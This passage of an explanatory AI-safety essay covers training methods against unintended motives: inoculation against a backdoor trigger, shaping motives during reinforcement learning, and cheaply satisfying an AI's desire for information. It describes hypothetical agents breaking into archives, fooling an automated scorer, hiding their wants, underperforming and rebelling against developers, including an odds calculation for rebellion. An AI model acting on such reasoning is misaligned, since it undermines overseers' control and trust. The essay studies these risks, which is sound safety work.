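The trainer still has to know roughly what to ask for. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to misbehave whenever a secret marker appeared in a request. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" largely prevented this without identifying the marker, but instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective. A trainer who never suspected curiosity probably wouldn't write the right instruction.

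Tests of the method covered only models that learn from fixed examples, though Anthropic's experiments on cheating at programming tasks suggest it can also work in reinforcement learning. For the research agent, the method would have failed if the agent kept opening spare folders without the instruction, or stopped opening useful ones.

### Choosing between motives that earn the same reward

Inoculation is one example of a broader approach. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) argues that during reinforcement learning a model tries out different motives as well as different actions. Many motives can lead to the same action, so the reward has much less control over a model's motives than over its behaviour.

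The problem described in premise 2 also lets a trainer favour one of these motives without making the agent give up any reward. Training is then less likely to undo the choice than if the trainer had blocked an action that earns reward. This challenges premise 1, since a motive's usefulness would no longer determine whether the agent acquires it.

According to the essay, models are fairly well-intentioned before their most intensive reinforcement learning, and the greatest risk lies in that stage. Trainers should therefore influence motives before and during it, rather than wait for bad behaviour. They could change the model's instructions, adjust internal activity associated with its character, or give it a way to report faulty tasks. They could also discard attempts that show unwanted reasoning. For example, if two attempts by the research agent open the same files and give the same right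 answer, the trainer could keep the one whose reasoning connects each file to the question and discard the one whose reasoning shows only curiosity about what else is in the folder.

The weakness of this example is that the agent may learn only to write better reasons. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* compares this to people who sincerely attribute their behaviour to motives that don't drive it. Discarding attempts may not work either, because a model trained on the remaining ones can still pick up the trait the trainer tried to remove. The essay calls the evidence for its approach "suggestive rather than decisive", since no experiment has separated the effect of shaping motives from that of shaping actions.

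A network may also learn a general desire for information more easily than a narrower one. If so, later training might bring the general desire back.

The test with the locked answer could help check whether shaping agents' motives works. A trainer could give two groups the same tasks and rewards, but shape the motives of only one. If both groups then sacrificed the same number of steps to open a folder they couldn't use, the shaping would have changed at most how the agents explained themselves.

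### Satisfying the desire cheaply

A trainer who can't remove a desire for information might be able to tolerate it. The general case for this appeared in 2026 and rests on a comparison between hunger and unintended desires in AI systems. A hungry person may steal, but hunger does little harm where food is easy to get. Similarly, an AI's unintended desire may be dangerous mainly because the AI can satisfy it only by getting round its developers. If the desire takes few resources to satisfy, the developers could satisfy it for as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control.

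Developers would first offer the AI choices between guaranteed outcomes and gambles, to find out what it wants and how much would be enough. Suppose it values what they promise at 99 per cent of the most it could ever get, and would lose everything if it rebelled and failed. It then gains from rebelling only if its chance of success is more than 0.99 times the chance that the developers keep their promise.

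This approach accepts all four premises. It denies only that trainers always need to remove an unintended motivation, and even its supporters see serious limits:

- The AI may hide what it wants, or may not believe that developers will keep their word.
- It may work less hard once it has what it wants, and training it to work harder may make it harder to satisfy.
- If it also has a small desire for power, satisfying everything else could leave that desire in charge.
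- An AI far more powerful than people might take control anyway.

The research agent's trainer could offer it a library of harmless files to read after each task. Whether this would keep it from breaking into an archive depends on how quickly its interest fades. If 100 files gave it nearly all the satisfaction it could get from reading, it would have little reason to break in. But the agent in the earlier example never lost interest, so it valued an archive of 10 million files 100,000 times as much as a library of 100. If it had only the library to lose, it would risk a break-in with any chance of success above 1 in 100,000.

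The comparison with hunger also fails because eating uses up food, while a fact stays useful after an agent learns it. Satisfying a desire for information can make an agent better at pursuing everything else it wants. The trainer could erase the agent's memory of the library after each visit, but that wouldn't satisfy an agent that wanted to keep its knowledge.

Some information is harmful to provide even when providing it takes no effort. A full description of the automated scorer would probably have satisfied many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it would also have helped them fool the scorer.

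This treatment therefore suits a desire for information only if harmless facts satisfy the agent and it wants a limited number of them. The trainer could check by letting the agent read in the library and then repeating the test with the locked answer. If the agent still gave up as many steps to open a useless folder, the library would not have satisfied it.
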